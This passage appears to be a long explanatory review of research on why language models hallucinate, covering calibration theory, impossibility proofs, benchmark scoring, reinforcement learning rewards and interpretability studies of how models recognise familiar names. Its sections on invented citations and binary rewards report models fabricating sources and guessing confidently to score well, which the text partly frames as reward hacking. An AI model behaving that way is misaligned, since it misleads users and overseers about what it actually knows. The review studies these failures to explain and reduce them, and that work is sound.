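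Miao and Kearns then trained four older neural networks, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, fewer monofacts meant fewer hallucinations. They also tried to lower the hallucination rate by deliberately making calibration worse, repeating a random 5 per cent of the examples ten times late in training. In the smallest T5 model, this cut hallucinations by roughly 40 per cent, and the model's accuracy when prompted for a particular fact stayed about the same. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition made hallucination worse, and early repetition reduced it by only 8 to 10 per cent.

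The models are small, and the biographies were added in fine-tuning, after pretraining. The published paper also lists two reviewers whose initials and employers match those of Kalai and Vempala, so the check was less independent than it could have been. Still, the experiments support the claim that rare facts cause errors, at least where researchers can control how often each fact appears.

### Patterns that a model has missed

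A model can also be wrong about facts that follow a pattern, because it has not learned the pattern. Kalai and colleagues' inequality applies here too. If no setting of a model's parameters lets it reliably tell true statements of some kind from false ones, it will make errors when it writes such statements, whatever the setting.

They illustrate this with trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the two before it. In the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind", the first word determines whether "her" or "his" is correct. A trigram model uses only "out of" to predict that word, so it must assign the same probabilities in both sentences. If the two openings are equally common and "her mind" and "his mind" are the only possible endings, it will be wrong at least half the time.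 More training text would not help, but a model that can use earlier words can easily choose correctly.

Letter counting is a more recent example. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. It receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, and has to have learned which letters each contains. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company that writes out its working before it answers, counts letters reliably. It spells the word out and checks each letter, which avoids having to count letters inside longer tokens. Assuming the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues infer that V3 miscounts because it is a poor model. A better model can eliminate miscounting, even for words nobody has asked about.

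### Copied errors, unfamiliar questions and hard problems

Post-training reduces some of the errors that base models copy from their training text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Models also make errors when a question differs from those in their training text. For example, a model asked whether two pounds of feathers or one pound of lead is heavier may say they weigh the same, which is the usual answer to the riddle about a pound of each. Kalai and colleagues use the original riddle as their example, but it illustrates the point less well because it is well known.

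Some questions have a definite answer that no feasible computation can find. Suppose a user gives a model an encrypted message and asks what it says. If the cipher is secure, nobody without the key can tell the right message from a random one better than chance. The classification error rate is therefore about one half, and by the inequality a calibrated model trained to answer such questions will almost always be wrong, even though "I don't know" would be a valid reply. The encrypted text and the key fully determine the message, so it is not an arbitrary fact, but it is just as hard to predict without the key.

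### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several papers argue that no language model can be free of hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines a formal world in which a computable rule gives the one correct answer to every question. In that world, a model hallucinates if, however much it trains, it still answers at least one question differently from the rule.

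The proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. It lists all the models, at every stage of their training, as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on, and lists all the questions in the same way. It then defines the correct answers so that the answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question n differs from the answers of models 0 through n, every model is wrong infinitely often.

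The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion about real models seems too strong. The proof starts with a list of models and constructs facts that contradict them. It shows that for any such list there is a possible world in which all the models give false answers, but there is no reason to think that the facts about birthdays or case law came about that way. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one. Their better argument uses real tasks that take too long to compute, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. At n = 50 there are more than a quadrillion strings, and no existing model can write them all out, but a response that the list is too long would not be a hallucination.

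A model can make infinitely many errors and still be wrong only rarely. In the same way, there are infinitely many powers of ten, but only ten of them from one to a billion. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) states this view in its title.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, restate the diagonal argument and conclude that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible". Their proof that every model fails infinitely often contains a slip, since k mod (k + 1) is always k, but Xu and colleagues' construction does prove the claim. They also argue from the halting problem, the task of telling whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. If a model made only finitely many mistakes on this task, one could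 correct them with a lookup table and so solve the problem. The model must therefore make infinitely many.

This holds only if the model has to answer yes or no every time. A program could run the given program for an hour, answer "yes" if it finishes, and otherwise reply "I don't know", without ever being wrong. Mohsin and colleagues are right that refusing to answer is a sign of incompleteness, but it isn't a false statement.

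### The trade-off between breadth and validity

Another line of work studies how much a model must leave unsaid to avoid errors. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) considers a learner that sees valid statements one at a time and knows only that the full set of valid statements appears in a possibly infinite list of candidate sets. The paper proves that some learner can always reach a point after which everything it produces is new and valid.

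Suppose the valid statements are either all the whole numbers or all of them except one. A learner that always produces one more than the largest number it has seen may name the exception at first, but it never errs again once it has seen a number larger than the exception. It also leaves out any smaller numbers it hasn't seen. If 7 hasn't come up after a million examples, a learner deciding whether to include it must risk either stating a falsehood or omitting a truth. If 7 is the exception, no number of valid examples will prove it.

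Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm also gives up breadth to gain validity, and they asked whether this tradeoff is necessary, as *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) recounts. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that it is necessary for most lists of candidates. If valid examples alone would not eventually reveal which candidate is right, no program that writes one token at a time can end up producing every unseen valid statement and nothing else. Allowing a stable learner to omit a finite number of valid statements doesn't help.

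A learner that also sees examples of invalid statements can have both validity and breadth for any countable list of candidates. In the toy case, it only needs to be told that 7 is not in the set. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training can supply such examples. That seems right for falsehoods that follow a pattern, but nobody could label every false birthday.

Full breadth is also a demanding standard. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that covers half of the valid statements for any countable list, with only finitely many errors. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the examples may use up the other half. The paper's new results are for learners that may keep making errors forever, at a limited rate. This makes some otherwise impossible lists manageable, but for others no amount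 of error increases breadth. The practical relevance of these results is unclear, because they concern uncountable lists and the sets that computer programs can describe form a countable one.

Miao and Kearns' experiment probably involves the same trade-off. They warn that a model that has seen some facts ten extra times is more likely to repeat those facts. The model may make fewer false statements partly because it says fewer different things.

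### What abstention changes

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, so by their inequality it must be badly calibrated as a model of text. It says "I don't know" far more often than people do in writing.

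But poor calibration does not by itself prevent errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's earlier setting to prove that if a model gives some probability to statements outside its training data, it almost certainly gives some to false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. If the model spreads its probability widely over unseen statements, most of it lands on falsehoods, because true statements are rare. The model could instead concentrate on a few statements, but it has no way to pick the true ones.

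The proof assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for sums, because a model that has learned to add can get 17 + 38 right without having seen it. Das and Srivastava tested how far the result extends by training simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of the models' output that was new closely tracked the share that judges marked as errors. But the judges, one human and four language models, decided only whether a text could be a review, so the experiment measured garbled writing more than false statements.

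The impossibility results and the database program are therefore compatible. Errors are inevitable only if a model must answer every question and may not abstain. The database program can do so little that it is poor evidence that a useful assistant can reach zero errors. The lowest error rates on AA-Omniscience are better evidence that a capable model can get close, though the models that achieve them leave many questions unanswered.

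Pretraining does not teach a model when to abstain. People tend to write down a birthday when they know it, so the training text contains many more dates than admissions of ignorance, and a calibrated base model reproduces that proportion. The learner that Kalai and colleagues construct for their theorem answers each question with "I don't know" exactly as often as the text does, whether or not its training data contained the answer. If the text nearly always gives a date, so does the learner, and it picks the date at random for a person absent from its training data.

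## Why later training leaves the habit of guessing in place

Post-training could break a base model's habit of giving a date for any stranger's birthday, since it doesn't require the model to reproduce the proportions of its training text. Kalai and colleagues think the habit persists because of how developers grade answers. The evidence for this is strongest when developers use those grades as rewards in training. But the worked examples that models imitate also contribute, and some confident errors don't come from ignorance.

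### Why abstaining never gets the best score

Binary grading gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Suppose that a question has n plausible answers and that at least one of them is right. Then:

Expected score for abstaining = 0

Expected score for the likeliest answer = its chance of being right ≥ 1/n > 0

Among n possible answers, the most likely one has at least a 1/n chance of being marked correct, because the n chances add up to at least 1. So abstaining is never the best reply, however little the model knows. If a tester asks for 1,000 strangers' birthdays, a model that always abstains scores 0, while one that guesses scores 2.7 on average. The guessing model also makes about 997 false statements, but it loses no points for them.

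Kalai and colleagues point out that web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still beats an abstention whenever the search finds nothing useful. Their proof assumes that abstentions always score zero, but some tests contain questions whose correct answer is "nobody can tell". For example, a bias test asks which of two people planted a bomb when the text doesn't say. A penalty for wrong answers, like the one in AA-Omniscience's net score, can also make abstaining score better than guessing.

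### Nine benchmarks out of ten

In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks treated abstentions. They took eight from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Nine of the ten gave abstentions no credit. On SWE-bench, a model that responds "I can't find the fault" gets the same score as one that submits a broken repair.

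The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' messages on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply, which may contain factual errors or hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Kalai and colleagues inferred this from the wording of the grading instructions, so this result is less certain than the other nine.

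Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and rankings have changed since. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, for instance, now gives some weight to avoiding hallucination.

OpenAI's results from 2025 show that ranking models by accuracy can hide other differences between them. Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns of the table give values calculated from their figures with the AA-Omniscience formulas.

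| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | 99% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | 33% |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy than the newer model. It attempted 51 more questions, getting two more right and 49 more wrong. The comparison shows that a model may have to give up little accuracy to avoid most of its false statements. It can't show how grading affected either model, because the two differ in more than their willingness to guess.

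### From a scoring rule to a habit

A benchmark measures a finished model without changing its parameters. Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but argue that scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. This incentive would be a weak explanation if it were the only link between benchmarks and guessing, but developers also use the benchmarks' scoring rule as a reward in reinforcement learning, where it changes the model directly.

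In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose that out of eight attempts, one is right, four are wrong and three are abstentions. With a binary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the average is 1/8, so training encourages the right answer and discourages the other seven equally. If none of the eight is right, they all score the average of 0 and nothing changes. This reward therefore makes abstaining less likely on some questions and never makes it more likely.

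*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small open models, which anyone can download. It used Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google. The "prompt only" rows show how each model did without further training, when the prompt allowed it to abstain if unsure.

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
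| Llama, after imitating correct answers | 40.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama, after binary rewards | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt only | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen, after imitating correct answers | 30.1 | 69.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, after binary rewards | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 |

Binary rewards eliminated abstention in both models early in training. Qwen had abstained on about a third of the questions, and its wrong answers rose by 18.5 points, whereas Llama had rarely abstained, and its wrong answers fell by 11.6 points because it became more accurate. Qwen's accuracy also rose, by 14 points, so some of its earlier abstentions were probably too cautious. A binary reward can therefore reduce errors while eliminating abstention, the only reply that would prevent the remaining errors. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that the standard binary reward also fails to teach models that search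 for answers when to abstain.

The habit of guessing can spread beyond the kind of question used in training. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all answerable, then tested them on unanswerable questions. In some cases the training cut the rate of "I don't know" replies by more than 80 per cent. On two sets of unanswerable mathematics problems, the trained models abstained at most 8 per cent of the time. Although the training contained only mathematics, three of the four models abstained on at most 9 per cent of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, and the fourth on 16 per cent.

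In one of their examples, somebody writes a run of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The researchers had removed the original problem's condition that the run started at 1, so many answers fit. The trained model assumed that there were eighteen numbers and concluded that the missing one was 37. Its algebra was mostly sound, but it had made up how many numbers there were, even though the prompt told it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

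### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, were an early sign that post-training could make a model's probabilities a less reliable guide to whether its answers are right. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities for the options A, B, C and D matched how often those options were right less closely after reinforcement learning than before.

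A simple calculation shows how rewards can do this. Take a type of question on which the model's information points to A, and A turns out to be right 60 per cent of the time and B the other 40. In pretraining the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. Now suppose the model gets 1 for a right answer, and let q be its probability of choosing A:

Expected reward = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

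This is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the model towards choosing A every time. The probability it computes for A rises towards 100 per cent on questions where A is right only 60 per cent of the time. A is still the best guess, but the probability no longer shows that it is a guess.

The measurements don't show whether this happened to GPT-4, whose training also relied on human preferences. None of the options let the model abstain, so the result applies only to the probabilities it computed.

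### Raters who mark down hedging

Many developers also train on human judgements. People compare pairs of replies, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. The assistant then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters can't check a fact, they may well judge a reply partly by how sure it sounds.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined collections of such comparisons and found that raters were biased against hedged text. They also chose plain statements 9 per cent more often than emphatic ones. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones the lowest score. So raters seem to penalise doubt more than they reward emphasis. A plain answer such as "15 June" would do very well, since it contains neither hedging nor emphasis.

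Models trained on human preferences used more emphatic phrases than hedges, whereas base models and models trained only on worked examples did the opposite. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model tested gave higher scores to replies that stated high confidence, though some did so much more than others. Models trained on human feedback also consistently overstated their confidence when they gave it as a number. Both studies are from 2024, and developers may since have corrected for the bias, but the results show how ordinary preferences can teach a model to sound certain without anyone intending it.

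### Which model to release

Developers also choose between versions of a model before release, and a version that guesses will score higher on tests with binary grading. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included results from Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench and GPQA, none of which gave credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't be enough to offset this. They contrast the problem with that of a model that begins too many replies with "Certainly". One test can be enough to correct that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's scores on other tests, but a model that learns to abstain loses points on all the others.

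The number of points a model loses by abstaining depends on which questions it leaves unanswered. If it abstains on 30 per cent of a test, and only where its chance of being right is below 10 per cent, it gives up fewer than 3 points in 100. That loss could still move a developer out of first place in a close ranking. But OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it scored two points below o4-mini on SimpleQA, and Google cut its models' hallucination rates sharply in 2026. Competition for accuracy evidently doesn't force developers to release models that always guess. The release decision is therefore the least certain link between grading and guessing, especially as Kalai and colleagues don't document a case of a developer choosing a model because it guessed.

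### Learning to answer from worked examples

Before training a base model with rewards, developers usually fine-tune it on example questions with good answers. If an example contains a fact that the model never learned in pretraining, the example may teach the model to give answers that its own knowledge doesn't support. Several researchers had suspected this before Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested it on a version of Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

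They first tested which facts the model could already recall. They gave it each question with ten different sets of sample questions and answers, and for each set took the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If none of these 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of the same size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions.

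The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes through the examples, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen. A simple equation described the pattern well:

Accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

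In a training set that is half known and half unknown, learning the unknown half therefore lowers accuracy by about 4 points. The worst case was a model trained only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on questions that the base model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6 per cent at the best stopping point to 55.8 per cent after 50 passes through the training data.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". With training stopped at the best point, the model then answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right and 22 wrong, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong when it had learned to answer every question.

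They believed that the damage probably came from learning to answer without a basis in knowledge. A later study that shares an author with theirs, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), points to a different cause. It found the same effect in newer Qwen and Llama models, whose accuracy on familiar facts peaked at about 93 per cent and then dropped by about 15 points as they learned new ones. To find out why, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model invented facts about places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with codes such as "Loc_fcfb42". If the model were learning to answer regardless of what it knew, both kinds should have done similar damage. But learning that Bergadena is in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan, while even a million facts about coded places caused almost no forgetting.

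New facts therefore seem to damage old ones mainly by interfering with similar information already in the model, which is a different fault from guessing. Kaplan and colleagues count an error only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, so their result can't show whether worked examples also make models guess when they never knew the answer. The table from Gao and colleagues suggests that they do. After training to imitate correct answers, neither model abstained at all, and Qwen's wrong answers rose from 44.5 to 69.9 per cent, a larger rise than under binary rewards.

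### Invented citations at each stage of training

If post-training teaches models to make things up, the change should be visible when models from the same family are compared across training stages. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for it in citations. "Reward hacking" means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. A fake citation fits this definition well because it looks like evidence to anyone who doesn't look it up. Naboulsi publicly registered his predictions and methods before testing any models, which left him less room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

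He wrote 900 questions on American federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third were about real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. He tested twelve open models, made up of three model families at four stages each: the base model, the model after training on worked examples, the model after training on preferences, and the final release. Each model answered every question under four prompts. A program checked the citations against databases, and a language model with web access reviewed those the program couldn't confirm.

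On the obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation rose from 4.8 per cent in base models to 56.7 per cent at the final stage. The base-model figure understates how prone these models are to inventing citations, because they rarely cite anything. Only 5 per cent of answers from one base model contained a citation, compared with 76 per cent from its final release. Most of the rise had occurred by the end of training on worked examples, before training on preferences or rewards began. This timing fits poorly with the idea that rewards are the main cause.

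When Naboulsi changed only the prompt, to ask for at least two citations, the share of answers with an invented one rose from 34.2 to 73.7 per cent in post-trained models but fell from 9.0 to 0.8 per cent in base models. The difference between the two changes is 47.8 points. Longer answers don't explain this difference, since a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources produced far fewer invented citations. With three more models the difference was 41.5 points, although one of them, a base version of Qwen, invented more citations when asked for sources, as post-trained models do.

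But his main prediction about training failed. He had expected invented citations to rise most steeply for obscure works, which have real citations that the model is unlikely to have memorised, but they rose about as much for well-known works. Twelve models gave him only a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size he expected. With fifteen models the chance was 83 per cent, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

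Naboulsi acknowledges a simpler explanation for the effect of the prompt. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that has to supply two citations and can't look anything up will probably invent them, even if training never rewarded fake citations. Telling these explanations apart would require changing the reward during training, and he only compared finished models. He did show that a careless reward could favour inventing citations. A simple scoring model based only on the surface features of citations rated the final release above the base model in 86 per cent of pairs, almost entirely because the final release cited more.

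The exact rates are less reliable than the differences between them. Only Naboulsi labelled citations by hand to test the checking system, and its labels matched his on about 72 per cent of a sample weighted to represent the study. The reviewing model also became more likely to label citations fake partway through, though he found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others. Even with these weaknesses, the study is strong evidence that post-training does not remove the habit of inventing sources, at least in open models of this size.

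### Errors that aren't guesses

Models also give wrong answers when they seem to have the facts they need. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied these errors with 2,925 questions. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out, and the model has to name the other. For example, the model might have to choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi for a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The right answer is Fermi, but the words "special relativity" point strongly to Einstein.

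They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 at low and high reasoning settings, without web search. Error rates ranged from 2.5 per cent for Gemini to 37.2 per cent for DeepSeek without reasoning. More reasoning cut Claude's rate from 23.9 to 6.2 per cent but slightly raised Gemini's. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight combinations of model and setting made no errors.

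The researchers also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist. In 36 to 80 per cent of the errors, depending on the model and setting, the model had answered both of these checks correctly. It got both wrong in at most 5.5 per cent. So most of these mistakes don't seem to come from simple ignorance, although a model could get a check right by luck.

Models also failed when the prompt contained everything they needed. In one example, the user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, Gemini got 3.6 per cent wrong, GPT 8.8, Claude 16.2 and DeepSeek 36.4.

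Hu and colleagues explain these errors by the frequency of associations in the training text, where short distances go with walking and relativity goes with Einstein. Their mathematical argument assumes that the prompt doesn't change which of the two options the model favours, so it comes close to assuming its conclusion. They also couldn't see the models' training data. And a simple preference for famous names doesn't fit their results, as the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The evidence that models fail to use facts they can state elsewhere is stronger than the explanation for it. (Gemini helped to write the scientist questions, so its low error rate there may be flattering.)

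Better rewards for abstaining might do little to prevent errors like those Hu and colleagues found, because the model would first need some sign that its answer was doubtful. When the researchers applied three standard measures of uncertainty to a small Llama model's answers about the scientists, the measures scored between 0.53 and 0.58 at picking out the wrong answers, where 0.5 is no better than chance. However, the study did not examine failures to abstain, and its questions offered only two choices.

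## How a model recognises what it knows, and how that fails

To abstain when it should, a model needs an internal signal that differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Researchers have found such signals in many models, mostly small ones. By changing these signals, they have made models abstain on questions about famous people and invent facts about unknown people. But the best-studied signal indicates whether a name is familiar, and a model can recognise a name without having the fact needed to answer the question.

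### Reading a model's internal activity

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28 layers, each of which produces 2,048 numbers per token. A single number rarely means anything by itself, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that they train on these lists. Suppose they want to know whether a model's activity just before it answers shows that the answer will be right. They record the list x for thousands of questions, note which answers turned out right, and choose a constant b and a set of weights w, one for each number, so that

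Estimated chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

is high for the right answers and low for the wrong ones. They then try the probe on new questions. If it works, the information is present in the model's activity, but the model may not be using it.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled answers. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each list by adding together a few patterns from a large stock:

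x ≈ c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Researchers call each pattern d a feature, and the number a in front of it measures how active the feature is. Nearly all of these numbers are zero at any moment. One autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B has 32,768 features and uses 50 of them at a time. Researchers name a feature after the kind of text that activates it, so the name is an interpretation and can be wrong.

Steering tests whether a feature affects what the model does. Researchers add a multiple of the feature's pattern, αd, to the model's activations, x, as the model runs and see whether the answer changes.

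Many of the results below are AUROC scores. An AUROC is the chance that a signal is higher for a random case of one kind, such as a right answer, than for a random case of the other, such as a wrong answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that respond to familiar names in Gemma 2, a family of open Google models. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models for facts about each one. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest.

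For each feature, they then compared how often it was active on the last token of a name:

Separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

They calculated this for each of the four kinds of name and ranked features by their worst result, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low. They also excluded features that were often active on random text. The best features were in the middle layers. The top known-entity feature is active on "12 Angry Men", and its counterpart for unknown names is active on "20 Angry Men" and the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

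In the steering tests, the researchers asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model abstained almost every time. The same change made it abstain on a question about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the model's weights so that no part of it could produce the feature's pattern, it abstained much less often.

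Strengthening the known-entity feature had a smaller effect, reducing abstention only slightly. In one published example, about an invented player called Wilson Brown, the unaltered model abstained and the steered model made up an answer. There is therefore stronger evidence that these features can cause abstention than that they can cause invention. Steering also had weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

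The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features also changed how the chat model behaved. Pretraining does little to teach a model to say "I don't know", but it evidently produces a signal of whether a name is familiar, and post-training seems to connect that signal to declining to answer. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the signal may be a form of self-knowledge, though perhaps limited to recalling facts.

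The features also affect recall. To answer a question about a person, later parts of the model refer back to the name and copy facts from it. Strengthening the unknown-name feature weakens this step, even for famous names. But the features had only a slight effect when the researchers asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew a name, and the model favoured "yes" even for names it didn't know.

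### A default of abstaining, and the misfire

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable imitation of the model out of 30 million features and worked out which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt. They then checked their findings by changing those features in the real model.

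Without chat formatting, Haiku completes the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In a chat, it replies that it can't find a record of a sports figure with that name. A group of "can't answer" features is behind this reply. Features that respond to the chat format activate the group, so Haiku abstains by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, known-entity and "known answer" features suppress the group, and Haiku answers "Basketball". Strengthening those features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

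The mechanism can also fail without any steering. Asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gives the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. The researchers' account runs as follows:

1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features, as it does for any question.
2. Karpathy's name activates several of the features that Jordan's name activates, though more weakly.
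3. These features suppress the "can't answer" features, so Haiku doesn't abstain.
4. Haiku must now produce a title. It associates Karpathy with deep learning, the field he works in, but apparently has no paper of his to recall.
5. It picks "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", one of the best-known papers in that field.

When the researchers strongly inhibited the familiarity features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually abstained. It also abstained, without any steering, when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Karpathy's fame therefore made the answer worse, because a familiar name can remove the default of abstaining even when the model lacks the particular fact.

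Some of the tests didn't fit this account. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku abstain on the Jordan question. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the model's natural activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says more broadly that declining is Claude's default behaviour, though the evidence comes from one model and a handful of names.

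### Errors about famous people

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) examines errors like the Karpathy one on a larger scale. Text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago, where he lived and taught, so a model may say he was born there instead of in Honolulu. The paper's example of a true statement based on the same association, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also false, and so illustrates the same kind of error. By contrast, a model that gives "Portland" as the birthplace of an unknown Brenda Johnston is using almost nothing it has learned about her.

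The researchers told such errors apart by blocking the flow of information from the name to the answer and measuring how much the model's probabilities changed. An error counted as "associated" with the name if this change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 prompts correctly and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Standard detection methods identified unassociated errors well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but their AUROCs on associated errors were only 0.48 to 0.69, which at the low end is no better than guessing. After being trained to abstain, the model did so on 82 per cent of unassociated errors but only 33 per cent of associated ones.

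The researchers conclude that a model's internal activity mainly shows whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because of how the researchers sorted the errors, since associated errors and correct answers both depend on the name by definition. But the two also looked alike in tests that didn't use the sorting method, such as a measure of how strongly the model represented the name.

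Associated errors are mostly about well-known subjects. They made up only 1 per cent of Llama's answers about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, but 14 per cent of its answers about the most-viewed, where they were nearly three in ten of the errors. People probably ask chatbots more often about famous subjects, so these hard-to-detect errors may be a larger share of what users see than the totals suggest.

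### Models that answer by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku's default doesn't hold for every model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema to Qwen3-1.7B. The model abstained on 147, all about events after its training data ended, and most of those questions mention a recent year. On 153 obscure questions about earlier events, it was wrong about two-thirds of the time and never abstained. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, an award that went to Rod Steiger.

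Kazei found features in Qwen for the language of abstention but none that marked an invented answer. He concludes that the model answers by default and abstains only when something prompts it to, such as a recent date.

His steering results also suggest caution about what earlier tests measured. Pushing Qwen's activity towards abstention made 97 per cent of its previously wrong answers begin with phrases such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30 per cent ended as abstentions, and the rest still gave an answer. Writing the opening for the model, without changing its internal activity, worked about as well, so the push seems to have changed little beyond the first words.

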